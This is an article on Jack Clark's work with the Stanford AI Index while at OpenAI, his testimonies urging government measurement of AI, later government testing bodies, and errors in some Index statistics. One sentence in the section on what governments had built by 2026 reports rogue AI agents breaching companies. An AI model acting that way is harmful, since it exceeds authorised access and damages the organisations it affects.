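# Jack Clark and the Stanford AI Index during his years at OpenAI

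## Clark's work at OpenAI and his positions on the AI Index

The AI Index is a Stanford University project that collects data on artificial intelligence and publishes it in a free report, usually once a year. The reports cover research papers, the performance of AI systems, investment, jobs, education and government policy. A steering committee of academics and people from industry directs the work. Jack Clark, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, sat on the committee from its start in 2017. During the first three reports, he was working at OpenAI, which later made ChatGPT.

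### The founding of the Index

The Index grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, or AI100, a long-term Stanford project endowed by the computer scientist Eric Horvitz and his wife, Mary Horvitz. AI100 publishes occasional reviews of the field. The first, published in autumn 2016, offered predictions about how AI would affect city life by 2030. Such reviews are too infrequent to keep up with a fast-moving field, and Russ Altman, who directed AI100, told Stanford News in *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* that its organizers wanted more continuous metrics to accompany them.

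Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford, came up with the Index and assembled its first steering committee. The four members were Shoham, Raymond Perrault of the research institute SRI International, the economist Erik Brynjolfsson (then at MIT) and Clark. They hired Calvin LeGassick as project manager. AI100, Google, Microsoft and the Chinese news company Toutiao paid for the first report, and OpenAI was listed as a sponsor later.

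Shoham complained that people arguing about AI were "flying blind", without the data to judge how much was going on. Stanford News compared the new Index to gross domestic product and the S&P 500. That was generous, because GDP is a single figure with an agreed method, whereas the first report tracked at least 18 separate measures, from course enrolment to speech recognition, and had only an experimental way of combining a few of them. The Index's more modest stated aim was to "facilitate an informed conversation about AI that is grounded in data", as quoted in *AI Experts Launch Data Index Report* from MIT IDE, the MIT institute that Brynjolfsson directed.

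The aim became more ambitious over the next few years. *The AI Index 2018 Annual Report* (Shoham, Perrault and colleagues, 2018) still described grounding a conversation. *The AI Index 2019 Annual Report* (Perrault, Shoham and colleagues, 2019) promised "unbiased, rigorously-vetted data" for policymakers, researchers, executives, journalists and the public. By its fourth edition, the AI Index (2021) aimed to be the world's most credible and authoritative source for data about AI.

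AI100 started the AI Index, but by the 2018 report Shoham was overseeing it under Stanford's Human-Centered AI Initiative, according to Stanford News' *A Stanford-led survey of trends in artificial intelligence finds advances*. Since 2019 it has been an independent initiative at the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), which Stanford set up that year.

### Clark at OpenAI

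Clark came to AI policy from journalism. In his own biography, he describes himself as a former technical journalist who covered distributed systems, quantum computers and AI research for publications including Bloomberg BusinessWeek and The Register. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) claims in its profile, *Jack Clark*, that he was at one point "the world's only neural network reporter".

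Clark was OpenAI's strategy and communications director when he testified before a U.S. House subcommittee in April 2018. The biography that the House published for the hearing lists AI policy and strategy as his focus, so his work probably changed little when he became policy director, a title he held by January 2020.

According to his biographies, Clark's policy work was largely to inform officials and security experts about AI. He took part in fact-finding events with the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, and with the Army Cyber Institute. He joined a task force on AI and national security at the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, and gave talks on the military and civilian uses of the same technology. His profile at the OECD, the intergovernmental economic organisation, is titled *Jack Clark*. It dates from his OpenAI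 years and describes him as working mainly on policy and safety. Measurement was part of this work from early on, and was one of the three subjects he chose to raise with the subcommittee in *Written Testimony of Jack Clark* (Clark, 2018), along with ethics and the workforce.

He also wrote a weekly newsletter, Import AI, which had more than ten thousand readers by the spring of 2018. Clark sometimes mentioned the Index in its dated issues, so they are the best evidence for when he held each position.

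### His place on the committee, edition by edition

Each report from 2018 on lists the steering committee near the front. Four people ran the project in 2017. By December 2018 five more had joined: James Manyika of the McKinsey Global Institute, Juan Carlos Niebles and John Etchemendy of Stanford, Terah Lyons of the Partnership on AI (a coalition of companies and nonprofits), and Barbara Grosz of Harvard. The same nine served in 2019. Two more, Deep Ganguli and Michael Sellitto, both then at Stanford, were on the committee by the 2021 report.

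| Edition | Published | Who led the committee | Clark's position | Clark's affiliation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2017 | Shoham, who had assembled it | One of four members | OpenAI |
| Second | December 2018 | Shoham, chair | One of nine members | OpenAI |
| Third | December 2019 | Shoham, chair; Perrault, report coordinator | One of nine members | OpenAI |
| Fourth | March 2021 | Clark and Perrault, co-directors | Co-director | OECD and GPAI |

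(GPAI is the Global Partnership on AI, an international body.)

The AI Index has no 2020 edition. Stanford HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) includes a list of past reports with entries for 2019 and 2021 but not 2020, and the 2021 report is labeled the fourth edition, so none is missing. The second and third reports came out in December, but the fourth came out in March, fifteen months after the third, so none was published in 2020. Annual editions followed.

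### When he became co-chair

Stanford HAI's *People of AI Index* lists Clark as a founding member in 2017 and co-chair from 2019 to 2024. The 2019 starting date for co-chair does not match the documents from that year.

As the table shows, the December 2019 report lists Shoham as chair, Perrault as report coordinator and Clark as an ordinary member. In *Import AI 178*, on 23 December 2019, Clark (2019) told his readers about the new report and added a disclaimer that also described him as a member of the steering committee and said he had spent part of the year working on the report. If he had been co-chair, the disclaimer would have been the natural place to mention it. On 7 January 2020, *The Artificial Intelligence Index*, an interview on the technology site Datamation, still introduced him as OpenAI's policy director and a member of the steering committee.

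The first dated document to give Clark the higher title is another newsletter, *Import AI 220* of 26 October 2020, in which he called himself and Perrault "co-chairs of the AI Index" (Clark, 2020). Two documents from the month before give him no title. *Measurement in AI Policy* (Mishra, Clark and Perrault, 2020) lists only affiliations, and Stanford HAI's interview with the same three people, *How Do Governments Track and Understand AI?* (2020), calls them all creators of the Index. Neither gives Perrault a title either, so the omission is little evidence that Clark was not yet co-chair.

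The change therefore most likely happened between January and October 2020. For 2019 to be right, the committee would have had to hand over in the last days of December, after Shoham had signed off the report as chair, and both Clark and Datamation would have had to use his old description afterwards. That is possible, but it seems more probable that Stanford counted from the 2019 report or from the academic year that began in autumn 2019, or that somebody filled in the dates from memory years later. HAI has not always been strict about such labels. In its September 2020 interview, it called Saurabh Mishra one of the three "creators", although he ran the 2019 report but was not among the four founders and does not appear on the 2018 title page.

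Sources differ on Clark's title. The 2021 report lists Clark and Perrault as co-directors and Shoham as founding director. Stanford HAI's *The 2021 AI Index* (2021), the announcement released with the report on 3 March, calls Clark co-chair, as does Stanford HAI's *HAI Weekly Seminar with Jack Clark* (2021), the notice for a talk he gave on the report four weeks later. Clark had been using "co-chair" for months by then. The two titles appear to refer to the same job.

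### Leaving OpenAI

On 4 January 2021, Clark (2021) told readers of *Import AI 230* that he had moved on from OpenAI "to work on something new with some colleagues", which became Anthropic. He was still publishing under an OpenAI email address in late September 2020, so he left between then and early January. He was one of a group who left. A commenter in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noted that Clark and the researcher Chris Olah had also announced their departures on Twitter.

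Clark worked at OpenAI when the AI Index published its 2017, 2018 and 2019 reports, and he was an ordinary committee member for all three. Judging by the October newsletter, he became co-chair before he left OpenAI and held both positions for a while, perhaps only a couple of months and at most about a year.

The 2021 report came out after Clark left OpenAI, but most of the preparation probably took place during his last year there. In the issue announcing his departure, he promised to unveil the report shortly, which suggests that it was well advanced. During 2020 the AI Index had surveyed more than 140 readers in government, industry and academia, and it expanded the chapter on technical performance in response. The finished report does not list OpenAI beside Clark's name, but if it is counted by when it was prepared, it is the only report from his OpenAI period that he helped to lead.

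### What Clark himself did

There is less evidence of Clark's personal contribution to the Index than his titles suggest, and much of it comes from him. The 2018 biography for the House describes him as helping to run the Index, and the OECD profile describes him as helping to develop it. Both phrases are typical of biographies that people supply for themselves, and neither identifies a specific task.

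Clark's best-documented contribution to the AI Index is the workshop on measuring AI that it held at Stanford on 30 October 2019, with over 150 participants. He wrote that he had helped to organise it, and he is one of three authors named on the resulting paper, whereas the annual reports of 2018, 2019 and 2021 each list ten or more.

Clark said he worked on the 2019 report for much of the year. He may well have worked on the chapter about technical performance. When he described the report's findings on language systems in his newsletter, he added comments he had gathered from Sam Bowman, a New York University researcher, about the two sets of language tests the report used to track progress. Perrault and colleagues also thank Bowman among the report's contributors. But Clark could equally have contacted Bowman only for the newsletter.

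He was also one of the people who spoke for the project. He gave the Datamation interview about the 2019 report and discussed the workshop paper on a podcast with Perrault. He also provided the main quotes in Stanford's announcement of the 2021 report and presented its findings at the HAI seminar that March.

Beyond this, the documents describe only a group. They do not show who chose the indicators, checked the figures or wrote a given chapter. The individuals they single out are usually people other than Clark. LeGassick managed the first report and Zoe Bauer the second. In 2019 Perrault coordinated and Mishra was both project manager and editor-in-chief. In 2021 Daniel Zhang was research manager and editor-in-chief, and Mishra was programme manager. Much of the data came from outside contributors, including the publisher Elsevier, LinkedIn, the job-market firm Burning Glass and dozens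 of others. There is no evidence that Clark produced any particular number in the first three reports. It is fair to say that he shared responsibility for them as a committee member and had greater responsibility for the fourth.

### After 2021

Clark stayed on as co-chair of the AI Index for several years after founding Anthropic. His own biography gives his time as a founding member as 2017 to 2024, but only his term as co-chair ended in 2024. When Stanford HAI (2026) announced six new committee members on 20 January 2026, it listed him among the continuing members, with Perrault and the computer scientist Yolanda Gil as co-chairs.

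By November 2026, Stanford HAI had moved Clark to emeritus status, and he is the only person listed as emeritus. Gil now shares the chair with Silvio Savarese, the chief scientist of Salesforce Research. Perrault is no longer listed. Of the four people who started the Index in 2017, Shoham and Brynjolfsson are still on the committee.

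## Deciding what governments need to know about AI

Clark argued that the right AI policy depends on how fast the technology is advancing. He said governments did not know the pace and should build their own capacity to find out. He made this argument to Congress twice while at OpenAI, in April 2018 and June 2019, and developed it in a 2021 paper after leaving.

### The 2018 testimony

Clark told the House subcommittee in 2018 that AI's capabilities define both its dangers and its opportunities, and that the rate of progress therefore sets the conditions in which politicians make decisions. One of his examples was fake video. Researchers invented techniques for generating images in 2014, and by 2017 people were using AI to put celebrities' faces into pornographic films. A government that had followed the research might have had up to three years' notice.

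He listed four things that his work on the AI Index had shown him were missing:

- Figures on the progress of self-driving cars, which the companies kept secret because they regarded them as proprietary.
- Standard environments for testing robots.
- Information, by state or by country, about the deployment of AI (its use in the world, as opposed to research on it) by governments and companies.
- Coordinated evaluation of whether AI was ready for areas such as healthcare.

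These gaps exist because car companies would not share their numbers, and because robotics laboratories had no common test and so produced few comparable numbers.

Clark wanted the government to run more competitions like the Cyber Grand Challenge, which the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held in 2016. He suggested robot manufacturing, drone navigation and AI safety as subjects. Competitions would help fill the gap in robotics, where teams lacked a common task and scoring, but they would not make car companies publish their figures.

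Clark also asked for long-term funding for measurement, perhaps with one agency as the "pre-eminent measurer of AI". His candidate was the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency for measurement and technical standards, which was already developing some AI metrics. More tentatively, he suggested reviving the Office of Technology Assessment, which produced more than 700 reports on technology between 1972 and 1995. He admired it as an unbiased, bipartisan way for the government to educate itself.

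Clark wanted AI's effect on employment measured more than anything else. Forecasts for 2020 differed even on whether AI would add or remove jobs overall. The World Economic Forum expected it to destroy about 7 million jobs and create 2 million, whereas the research firm Gartner expected it to destroy 1.8 million and create 2.3 million.

Clark thought a government should gather this information itself, even though it could in principle buy it all from outsiders, partly because officials who measure AI come to understand it and can then write better policy. He also told the subcommittee, with himself and the other witnesses in mind, that the surest way to get a correct view of a subject is to learn about it yourself.

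### The 2019 testimony

By June 2019, when he testified before the House science committee, Clark was more concerned with systems already in use. He wrote that AI had become "good enough" to deploy, and that Congress should ask what it was good enough at and for whom. He called for the equivalent of "a publicly funded weather forecasting service" for AI to help people anticipate problems. The comparison is imperfect because a weather service can take its own readings, while companies own much of the data on AI.

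Clark's most concrete proposal was a "bias test suite", a collection of datasets for checking whether a system works equally well for different people and objects. He suggested that NIST might develop it and that the government would use such tests continuously on systems for sale or in use. In his spoken statement, printed in the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence* (2019), he said the results should show the public what the systems were good at, what they were bad at and "who they're failing".

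Clark told Stanford HAI the following year that a face recognition system can earn a reasonable overall score and still be "weirdly bad" at recognising one group of people. A suite of tests avoids this problem, but Clark still wanted common units. He compared AI to a car industry without horsepower, in which one company advertises its engine in "foxpower" and another in "flypower".

Clark also asked federal agencies to be more open about the AI they bought and used. In a footnote, he explained that the AI Index's steering committee had spent over two years gathering data on deployment and had found it "piecemeal and partial". Companies and agencies had little reason to describe their systems, so the committee often learned of one only from a vendor's press release, a news report or a leak. Open procurement would fill only part of this gap, but that part needs the least cooperation from companies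 because the government is the customer.

### OpenAI's idea or Clark's?

The early evidence mostly suggests that the AI Index shaped the OpenAI policy team's ideas, rather than the reverse. Shoham, who was not at OpenAI, conceived the Index, and its first report came out before either of Clark's testimonies. In 2018 Clark told Congress that working on measurement had "significantly influenced my thinking" about what the government should do. In *Testimony of Mr. Greg Brockman*, given at another House hearing two months later, OpenAI's co-founder said the company was helping to develop the Index and aimed to turn that experience into recommendations for policymakers.

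Policy concerns probably had some influence on the Index as well. Clark told Datamation that he worked on it out of an "almost naive belief" that better data would help policymakers deal with the disruption AI would bring to work. He also helped to organise the 2019 workshop on measurement that Mishra and colleagues wrote up. So he brought a policy purpose to the project, even if the original idea was not his.

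It is harder to tell how much of the emphasis on measurement was Clark's own. It was certainly a company position by June 2018, when Brockman made measurement the first of two policy recommendations in his testimony. The second was to lay foundations for international coordination. He thought measurement was the practical place to start there too, because each government's measuring team would want to agree on common standards with its counterparts abroad. As OpenAI's strategy and communications director, Clark may well have helped prepare the testimony, so it is not independent evidence of what his colleagues thought.

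A letter OpenAI (2019) sent to NIST sixteen days before Clark's second testimony is better evidence of a wider interest. It has no named author, does not mention the AI Index and focuses on safety. OpenAI proposed an "AI Safety Testbed" with a computing cluster, a small robotics facility and a set of simulated environments open to everyone. In one kind, an AI system would have to learn a task in a hazardous virtual world without causing damage.

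OpenAI also wanted NIST to set standards for forecasts about AI. One standard would define a well-formed prediction, which gives a probability for a clearly defined event by a given date. Another would define a track record of foresight, meaning good results on past predictions under a rule such as the Brier score. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better. A forecast of 5 percent scores 0.0025 if the event does not happen and 0.9025 if it does. Clark had spoken to Congress about forecasting, but neither of his testimonies was this specific.

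Clark described himself as a "translator" within the policy team who spent perhaps half his time explaining technical trends to policymakers. In the 2019 interview *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, from 80,000 Hours, he said his colleagues Miles Brundage and Amanda Askell were producing "a lot of fundamental ideas", so he may not have originated all the ideas he presented. Others at OpenAI also did much of the measuring. 80,000 Hours' *Danny Hernandez on forecasting and the drivers of AI progress* lists a study of training compute by Clark and five others, and a later one on efficiency by Hernandez and Tom Brown alone.

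OpenAI remained interested in measuring AI after Clark left. Its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) discusses evaluating and auditing AI first among three topics, although NIST had raised all three. I would be overstating the case if I called measurement Clark's private cause.

Clark, however, stressed government capacity and deployment data most clearly in his own testimony, and he traced this emphasis to his work on the Index.

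### The 2021 paper

Clark was at Anthropic by August 2021, when he and Jess Whittlestone, a researcher at the University of Cambridge, published the fullest version of the argument in *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development*. Whittlestone and Clark (2021) defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. Clark's testimonies had not distinguished the two.

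In 2018 the Gender Shades project tested commercial face recognition systems and found that they performed inconsistently across genders and skin types. In 2019 NIST tested more than a hundred systems. Both audits were done at a single point in time, so their results go out of date as companies update their products. Whittlestone and Clark wanted governments to run such tests continuously.

Monitoring also lets governments compare trends. ImageNet is a widely used benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) for recognising objects in photographs, and researchers have built harder versions of it from confusing images, cartoons and sculptures. If scores rose on the original but not on the harder versions, a government would learn that systems were becoming more capable without becoming more reliable. If AI for attacking computer systems were improving faster than AI for defending them,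 a government could put more money into defence.

The proposal covered research as well as products. Governments could count papers and their authors' affiliations, a method called bibliometrics, to see which fields were growing and where. They could also use published papers to estimate the computing power behind large systems, as an early sign of who was likely to build the most capable ones.

Whittlestone and Clark worried that a government might set up a measurement body that "doesn't quite connect to the right parts of government". They therefore recommended starting with small pilot projects, each tied to a need that officials already had. Their eight suggestions included:

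- checking which people AI datasets represent, and paying for new data to fill the gaps;
- tracking the use of AI for economically important tasks, to prepare for changes in jobs;
- keeping a national record of harm caused by AI;
- monitoring how much of the talent, data and computing power each organisation controls.

Whittlestone and Clark argued that outside researchers could do some of the work, but that the government should set the objectives and keep the core datasets and tools. They cited the AI Index among existing attempts to compare countries, and said that the institutions behind these attempts tend to lack a government's access to data. Clark was helping to lead the Index at the time, so he was partly judging the limits of his own project.

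They predicted that if governments did not act, companies would deploy harmful systems that governments had no tools to address, and surprised politicians would pass hurried laws. Private funders would also introduce measurement schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". Companies had already helped to pay for the first AI Index report, which was the kind of work Clark wanted governments to do, though their funding did not make the Index a commercial scheme.

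In a later book chapter, *Information Markets and AI Development*, Clark (2023) added that AI researchers already used benchmarks to regulate themselves informally, and that governments could use the same benchmarks to steer the field. He also warned that benchmarks were becoming irrelevant faster and faster. This makes monitoring more expensive than the weather comparison suggests, because a government has to keep replacing its benchmarks.

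### Delay and secrecy

Meredith Whittaker, co-founder of the AI Now Institute at New York University, testified beside Clark in 2019 and wanted Congress to go much further. According to the House Committee on Science, Space, and Technology record, she argued that even a perfectly accurate system can cause harm if someone uses it to track and control vulnerable people. A bias test cannot show whether such uses should be allowed. She asked lawmakers to require impact assessments before anyone bought or used an AI system, and to make companies waive the trade secrecy that hindered oversight.

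Her argument suggests that Clark's approach could let a legislature fund tests and put off the harder decision about what to forbid. Clark did not offer measurement as a substitute for law, but in 2018 he hoped that shared ethical norms would spare the country "reactive regulation", and in 2021 he and Whittlestone promised both faster regulation and tools with "a lighter touch than regulation".

The worry grew stronger in 2023, when Anthropic asked for an extra $15 million for NIST's AI work and cited the 2021 paper. VentureBeat's *As AI risk grows, Anthropic calls for NIST funding boost* reported that the company presented this as simpler than other proposals at the time for a regulatory regime or a pause in AI development. Clark called it something "we could do today that doesn't require anything too wild". In 2019 he had told Congress that he could be blunt because OpenAI sold no commercial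 products. By 2023 Anthropic was selling commercial products and had an interest in how strict any regulation would be.

Still, regulators need tests. Whittlestone and Clark pointed out that the European Union's proposed AI law required assessments of high-risk systems. They added that companies might end up judging their own systems if governments were not involved in setting the standards. Published measurements can also change behaviour without a law. IBM updated its face recognition after the Gender Shades study, although Joy Buolamwini, who led that research, told the 2019 hearing that an Amazon vice president had tried to discredit a later study.

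Secrecy is a more serious problem for the proposal than delay. Whittaker told the committee that corporate secrecy made independent testing "nearly impossible". In a footnote, Whittlestone and Clark ruled out privileged access to companies' internal information and said governments should test what an ordinary customer could buy. They allowed for some confidential sharing of information about security threats. Limiting access in this way probably made the proposal easier for companies to accept, but it excluded unreleased models and systems that companies use only internally. It also left governments with little access to the figures on self-driving cars, the first gap on Clark's 2018 list.

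### What governments had built by 2026

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, comes closest to the idea of a government building its own expertise. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and studies the capabilities and impacts of advanced AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release and bringing technical talent into government. Ten other countries have set up similar bodies. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

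Testing before release goes beyond what Whittlestone and Clark asked for. But the institute has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri note. Taylor (2026), in *The UK's AI Security Institute*, describes it as being in a delicate position while calls for regulation grow. The institute may find it awkward to support rules that companies oppose, because it needs their permission to test their models.

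In the United States, NIST has taken on more of the role that Clark suggested for it. In July 2026 it announced a programme that grades AI models on exclusive data (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). The first phase covers quantum science, genomics and public safety (Bennet, 2026, *NIST Launches New Testbed Program to Evaluate AI Model Performance*). The programme resembles the testbed in OpenAI's 2019 letter, though it covers different subjects.

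NIST was an obvious choice, and Gender Shades built on a dataset and method that NIST had developed, so the resemblance is not evidence that Clark or OpenAI caused it.

Private companies also take part in the official work. The AI company Scale has a partnership with CAISSI, the US counterpart of the British institute. In October 2026, Scale published a benchmark to help agencies judge the risks of AI in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). This only partly fits the 2021 prediction about private funders, because Scale built the benchmark with a government partner and for the government's use. That is close to the mixed arrangement Whittlestone and Clark recommended.

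The White House has been less open than Clark wanted in 2019. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* that the White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing the hacking abilities of advanced models in August 2026, weeks after rogue AI agents had breached companies. It still had not published the framework in September, when CBS News ran *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

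Governments have made less progress on measuring deployment, the gap that most frustrated the AI Index's committee. In June 2026 EIG (2026), a Washington think tank, was still proposing basic additions to federal surveys. It wanted more regular estimates of how AI was spreading among businesses, and questions about AI in the survey that tracks hiring and layoffs. It also suggested surveying households to learn how many people use AI, what they use it for and how it affects their work.

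## Collecting the figures, and where they misled

The AI Index took most of its early figures from publishers, job sites, survey firms and public leaderboards, which had usually gathered them for other purposes. This let a small staff cover many topics. But the sources used different definitions, and some of the reports' most striking numbers came from combining measurements that were not comparable.

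### The sources

The Index measured research activity with publication and citation data, much of it from Scopus, Elsevier's database of peer-reviewed papers. In the 2018 report, Shoham and colleagues attributed 28 percent of the previous year's AI papers to Europe, 25 percent to China and 17 percent to the United States. Because a count gives every paper equal weight, they also compared how often other researchers cited each region's authors. The United States ranked first of the three on that measure, and its authors received 83 percent more citations than the world average for AI.

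The choice of which papers to count also mattered. Perrault and colleagues counted journal and conference papers together in 2019 and found that China had passed the United States in 2006. For journal papers alone, the AI Index's 2021 report shows China passing the United States briefly in 2004 and again in 2017. Both reports can be right, but a politician asking when China overtook the United States could have got answers eleven years apart from the same project.

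For data on jobs, the Index used Burning Glass, which collected postings from more than 45,000 websites, and LinkedIn, whose members list their own skills. McKinsey surveyed companies about their use of AI, and the Computing Research Association surveyed North American universities about their PhD graduates. Most of the figures on technical performance were results on existing benchmarks, taken from published papers and leaderboards.

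Perrault and colleagues generally left out countries where LinkedIn covered less than about 40 percent of the workforce, but they made exceptions for China and India because of their economic importance. India ranked first for AI skills, at 2.6 times the global average. In the jobs chapter they warned readers about the coverage, but in the introduction they praised India's "great AI skill penetration" without the warning. The measure compares people in the same occupations, which reduces the bias from low coverage, but Indians who join LinkedIn may still be unusually technical for their occupation.

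### How the reports grew

The 2017 report had two main groups of indicators. The first measured volume of activity, such as conference attendance and venture capital, and Stanford HAI describes it as the "how much" of the field. The second, which it describes as the "how good", measured technical performance, such as how well computers understand images. A forum of experts added the interpretation that the numbers lacked.

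Shoham and colleagues admitted in 2018 that the first report was heavily skewed towards North America, which they blamed on a shortage of partners elsewhere. They broke down more figures by country and added patents, downloads of robot software and new benchmarks.

The 2019 report had nine chapters and three times as many datasets as its predecessor. Among its findings:

- AI startups raised $40.4 billion in 2018, up from $1.3 billion in 2010.
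- 58 percent of the large companies in McKinsey's survey used AI somewhere in the business, but only 19 percent were taking steps to reduce the risks of algorithms they could not explain.
- More than 60 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2018, compared with 20 percent in 2004.
- More than 500 self-driving cars drove over 2 million miles in tests in California in 2018.

The last figure partly filled one of the gaps Clark had described to Congress, but mileage in one state is a poor measure of how well the cars drove.

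The 2021 report had only seven chapters, but the Index collected more of the data itself. It surveyed leading universities and found that the number of undergraduate courses teaching students to build or deploy AI models had doubled in four academic years. It also looked for data on ethics and concluded that the field generally lacked ethics benchmarks.

The Index now covers rather different topics. UNU's *What the 2026 Stanford AI Index Report Tells Us* counts nine chapters in the 2026 edition, including one on responsible AI. Science and medicine have their own chapters for the first time, according to Stanford HAI, and the report adds estimates of generative AI's economic value, early evidence of its effects on jobs, and a framework for analysing AI sovereignty, which roughly means a country's control over the AI it depends on.

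### Comparing countries

Perrault and colleagues called comparisons between countries "notoriously tricky" and declined to publish a single ranking. Instead, the 2019 report came with the Global AI Vibrancy Tool, a website where readers could rank 28 countries themselves on 34 indicators.

The tool converts each indicator to a scale from 0 to 100, on which the leading country scores 100. The reader then decides how much weight to give each indicator, or picks one of three ready-made settings: equal weights, national totals only, or figures per person only. The choice can reverse the result. China scored 100 for total AI journal papers but 12 for papers per person, on which Singapore scored 100.

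Equal weights favour countries that publish a lot. Of the 34 indicators, 21 concern papers and patents, which gives research output about 62 percent of the total weight. Another 10 concern the economy and 3 concern gender. Many of the 21 also overlap, because a country with many papers tends to have many citations. A country that used AI well but published little about it would score badly unless the reader changed the weights.

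The Index cut the tool to 22 indicators and 26 countries for the 2021 report.

### Two shares for the same jobs

The opening summary of the 2019 report gives two figures for AI's share of American job postings, 1.32 percent in October 2019 and 0.8 percent in 2019. Both appear to come from Burning Glass, and Perrault and colleagues did not explain the difference.

The gap is probably too large to be explained by one figure covering a month and the other a year. More likely, somebody reached 1.32 percent by adding up separate groups of skills. The report lists six groups for that October: machine learning (0.51 percent), artificial intelligence (0.28), neural networks (0.13), language processing (0.12), robotics (0.11) and image recognition (0.10). These add up to 1.25 percent, and a seventh group in the appendix, autonomous driving, could make up the remaining 0.07.

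Adding up the figures for the skill groups can count a job posting more than once, because one posting can ask for several skills. Burning Glass counted a posting as an AI job if it requested at least one skill on its list. A posting that asked for both machine learning and neural networks would count once in a proper total but twice in the sum. Perrault and colleagues called the groups "mutually exclusive", which is true of the skills but not necessarily of the postings.

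The state figures also support 0.8 percent. From 2018 to September 2019, Washington State had the highest share, at almost 1.4 percent, and most states were between 0.2 and 1 percent, so the national share could hardly have been close to Washington's.

Even the 0.8 percent figure depends on a broad definition of AI. Burning Glass's list includes servo motors and electromechanical systems, so a posting for a factory technician might have counted as an AI job.

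The 2021 report contains a smaller error. It lists the drop in American AI job postings, from 325,724 in 2019 to 300,999 in 2020, as 8.2 percent, but the correct figure is 7.6 percent. Someone seems to have divided the drop by the 2020 total instead of the 2019 total.

### From three hours to 88 seconds

One headline finding of the 2019 report was that the time needed to train a large image classifier on cloud computers fell from about three hours in October 2017 to 88 seconds by July 2019. Perrault and colleagues described the interval as a year and a half, but the dates are 21 months apart.

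The two times come from different benchmarks. The three hours come from DAWNBench, a Stanford project that timed how long a system took to reach 93 percent "top-5" accuracy on ImageNet, meaning the correct label was among the system's five best guesses. The 88 seconds come from MLPerf, an industry benchmark that uses "top-1" accuracy, which counts only the first guess. MLPerf's target was 75.9 percent, according to insideHPC's *Google Cloud and NVIDIA Set New Training Records on MLPerf v0.6 Benchmark* (2019).

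The report discloses the change of rule in a note under its chart, and the chart leaves out the MLPerf result. The summary at the front, which more people probably read, includes the result but not the note.

The 88 seconds also look like a mistake. *Scale MLPerf-0.6 models on Google TPU-v3 Pods* (Kumar, Bittorf and colleagues, 2019) gives the time for Google's entry as 76.9 seconds, or 1.28 minutes. The Index's note gives "1 minute and 28 seconds", so somebody probably misread the decimal. NVIDIA (2019) reported 80 seconds for the other leading entry, which does not match either.

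The starting point is also uncertain. On the next page, Perrault and colleagues describe the first DAWNBench entry, also from October 2017, which took more than 13 days. The three-hour entry was presumably the fastest that month. Measured from the first entry, the improvement would be nearly 13,000-fold instead of about 120-fold.

Training did become much faster. The time fell from three hours to 76.9 seconds, a factor of 140, and the different accuracy rules are unlikely to explain more than a small part of that. But Google used 1,024 of its specialised chips at once, so some of the gain probably came from using more hardware. The contest's rules also limited speed, since Kumar and colleagues reached 67.1 seconds on the same machine, partly by tuning a setting that entrants had to leave alone.

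Perrault and colleagues used training time to show how quickly developers could retrain a system on new data. They acknowledged that the figures were for "well-resourced actors", and few developers could use a thousand chips at once. Their cost figures are probably more useful for everyone else. The first DAWNBench entry cost $2,323, and by September 2018 the cheapest cost about $12, with the same accuracy requirement. Even this comparison somewhat overstates progress, because the first entry was not a serious attempt to save money.

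### How fast training compute grew

The Index took its chart of training compute from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero*, an analysis by Clark and five others that is better known as "AI and Compute". They found that the compute used in the largest training runs had grown 300,000-fold since 2012 and was doubling every 3.4 months. Before 2012, it had doubled about every two years.

The authors chose results that were well known, used a lot of compute for their time and came with enough information for an estimate. They counted the operations directly where they could. Otherwise, they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the training time, and usually assumed that the chips ran at a third of full speed. For AlexNet, the image classifier that begins the series, direct counting gave 0.0054 petaflop/s-days and the second method gave 0.0058. (A petaflop/s-day is a thousand trillion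 operations per second for a day, or about 10²⁰ operations.)

The arithmetic is simple. Eighteen doublings multiply a quantity by 2¹⁸, or 262,144, so growth of 300,000-fold takes slightly more:

log₂(300,000) ≈ 18.2 doublings

18.2 × 3.4 months ≈ 62 months

That is just over five years, about the time from AlexNet in autumn 2012 to DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero in autumn 2017. When the Index reported in December 2019 that compute "has been doubling every 3.4 months", the trend was already about two years out of date.

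OpenAI aimed for estimates accurate to within a factor of two or three, which is close enough for such a steep trend. If the last estimate were three times too high, the doubling time would rise only from 3.4 to about 3.7 months. Later researchers found slower growth mainly because they looked at different models and a longer period.

| Models | Period | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
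| OpenAI's selection | 2012 to 2017 | 3.4 months | about 11.5 times |
| 31 models in a 2022 reanalysis | 2012 to 2017 | 3.7 months | about 9.5 times |
| 93 models in the same reanalysis | 2012 to February 2022 | 5.7 months | about 4.3 times |
| Ten largest at any time | 2010 to May 2024 | about 5.0 months | 5.3 times |
| Ten largest, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018 to May 2024 | about 5.8 months | 4.2 times |

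The 2022 reanalysis nearly reproduced OpenAI's result for the same years. For models after 2017 alone, its estimate of the doubling time was 4.5 months. The doubling time for the whole decade was 5.7 months, longer than for either part, because the second trend starts below the end of the first. A few enormous systems, especially the AlphaGo programs, raised the end of the first trend, while the later sample included many ordinary-sized models, so a single line fitted through both periods is flatter than either trend.

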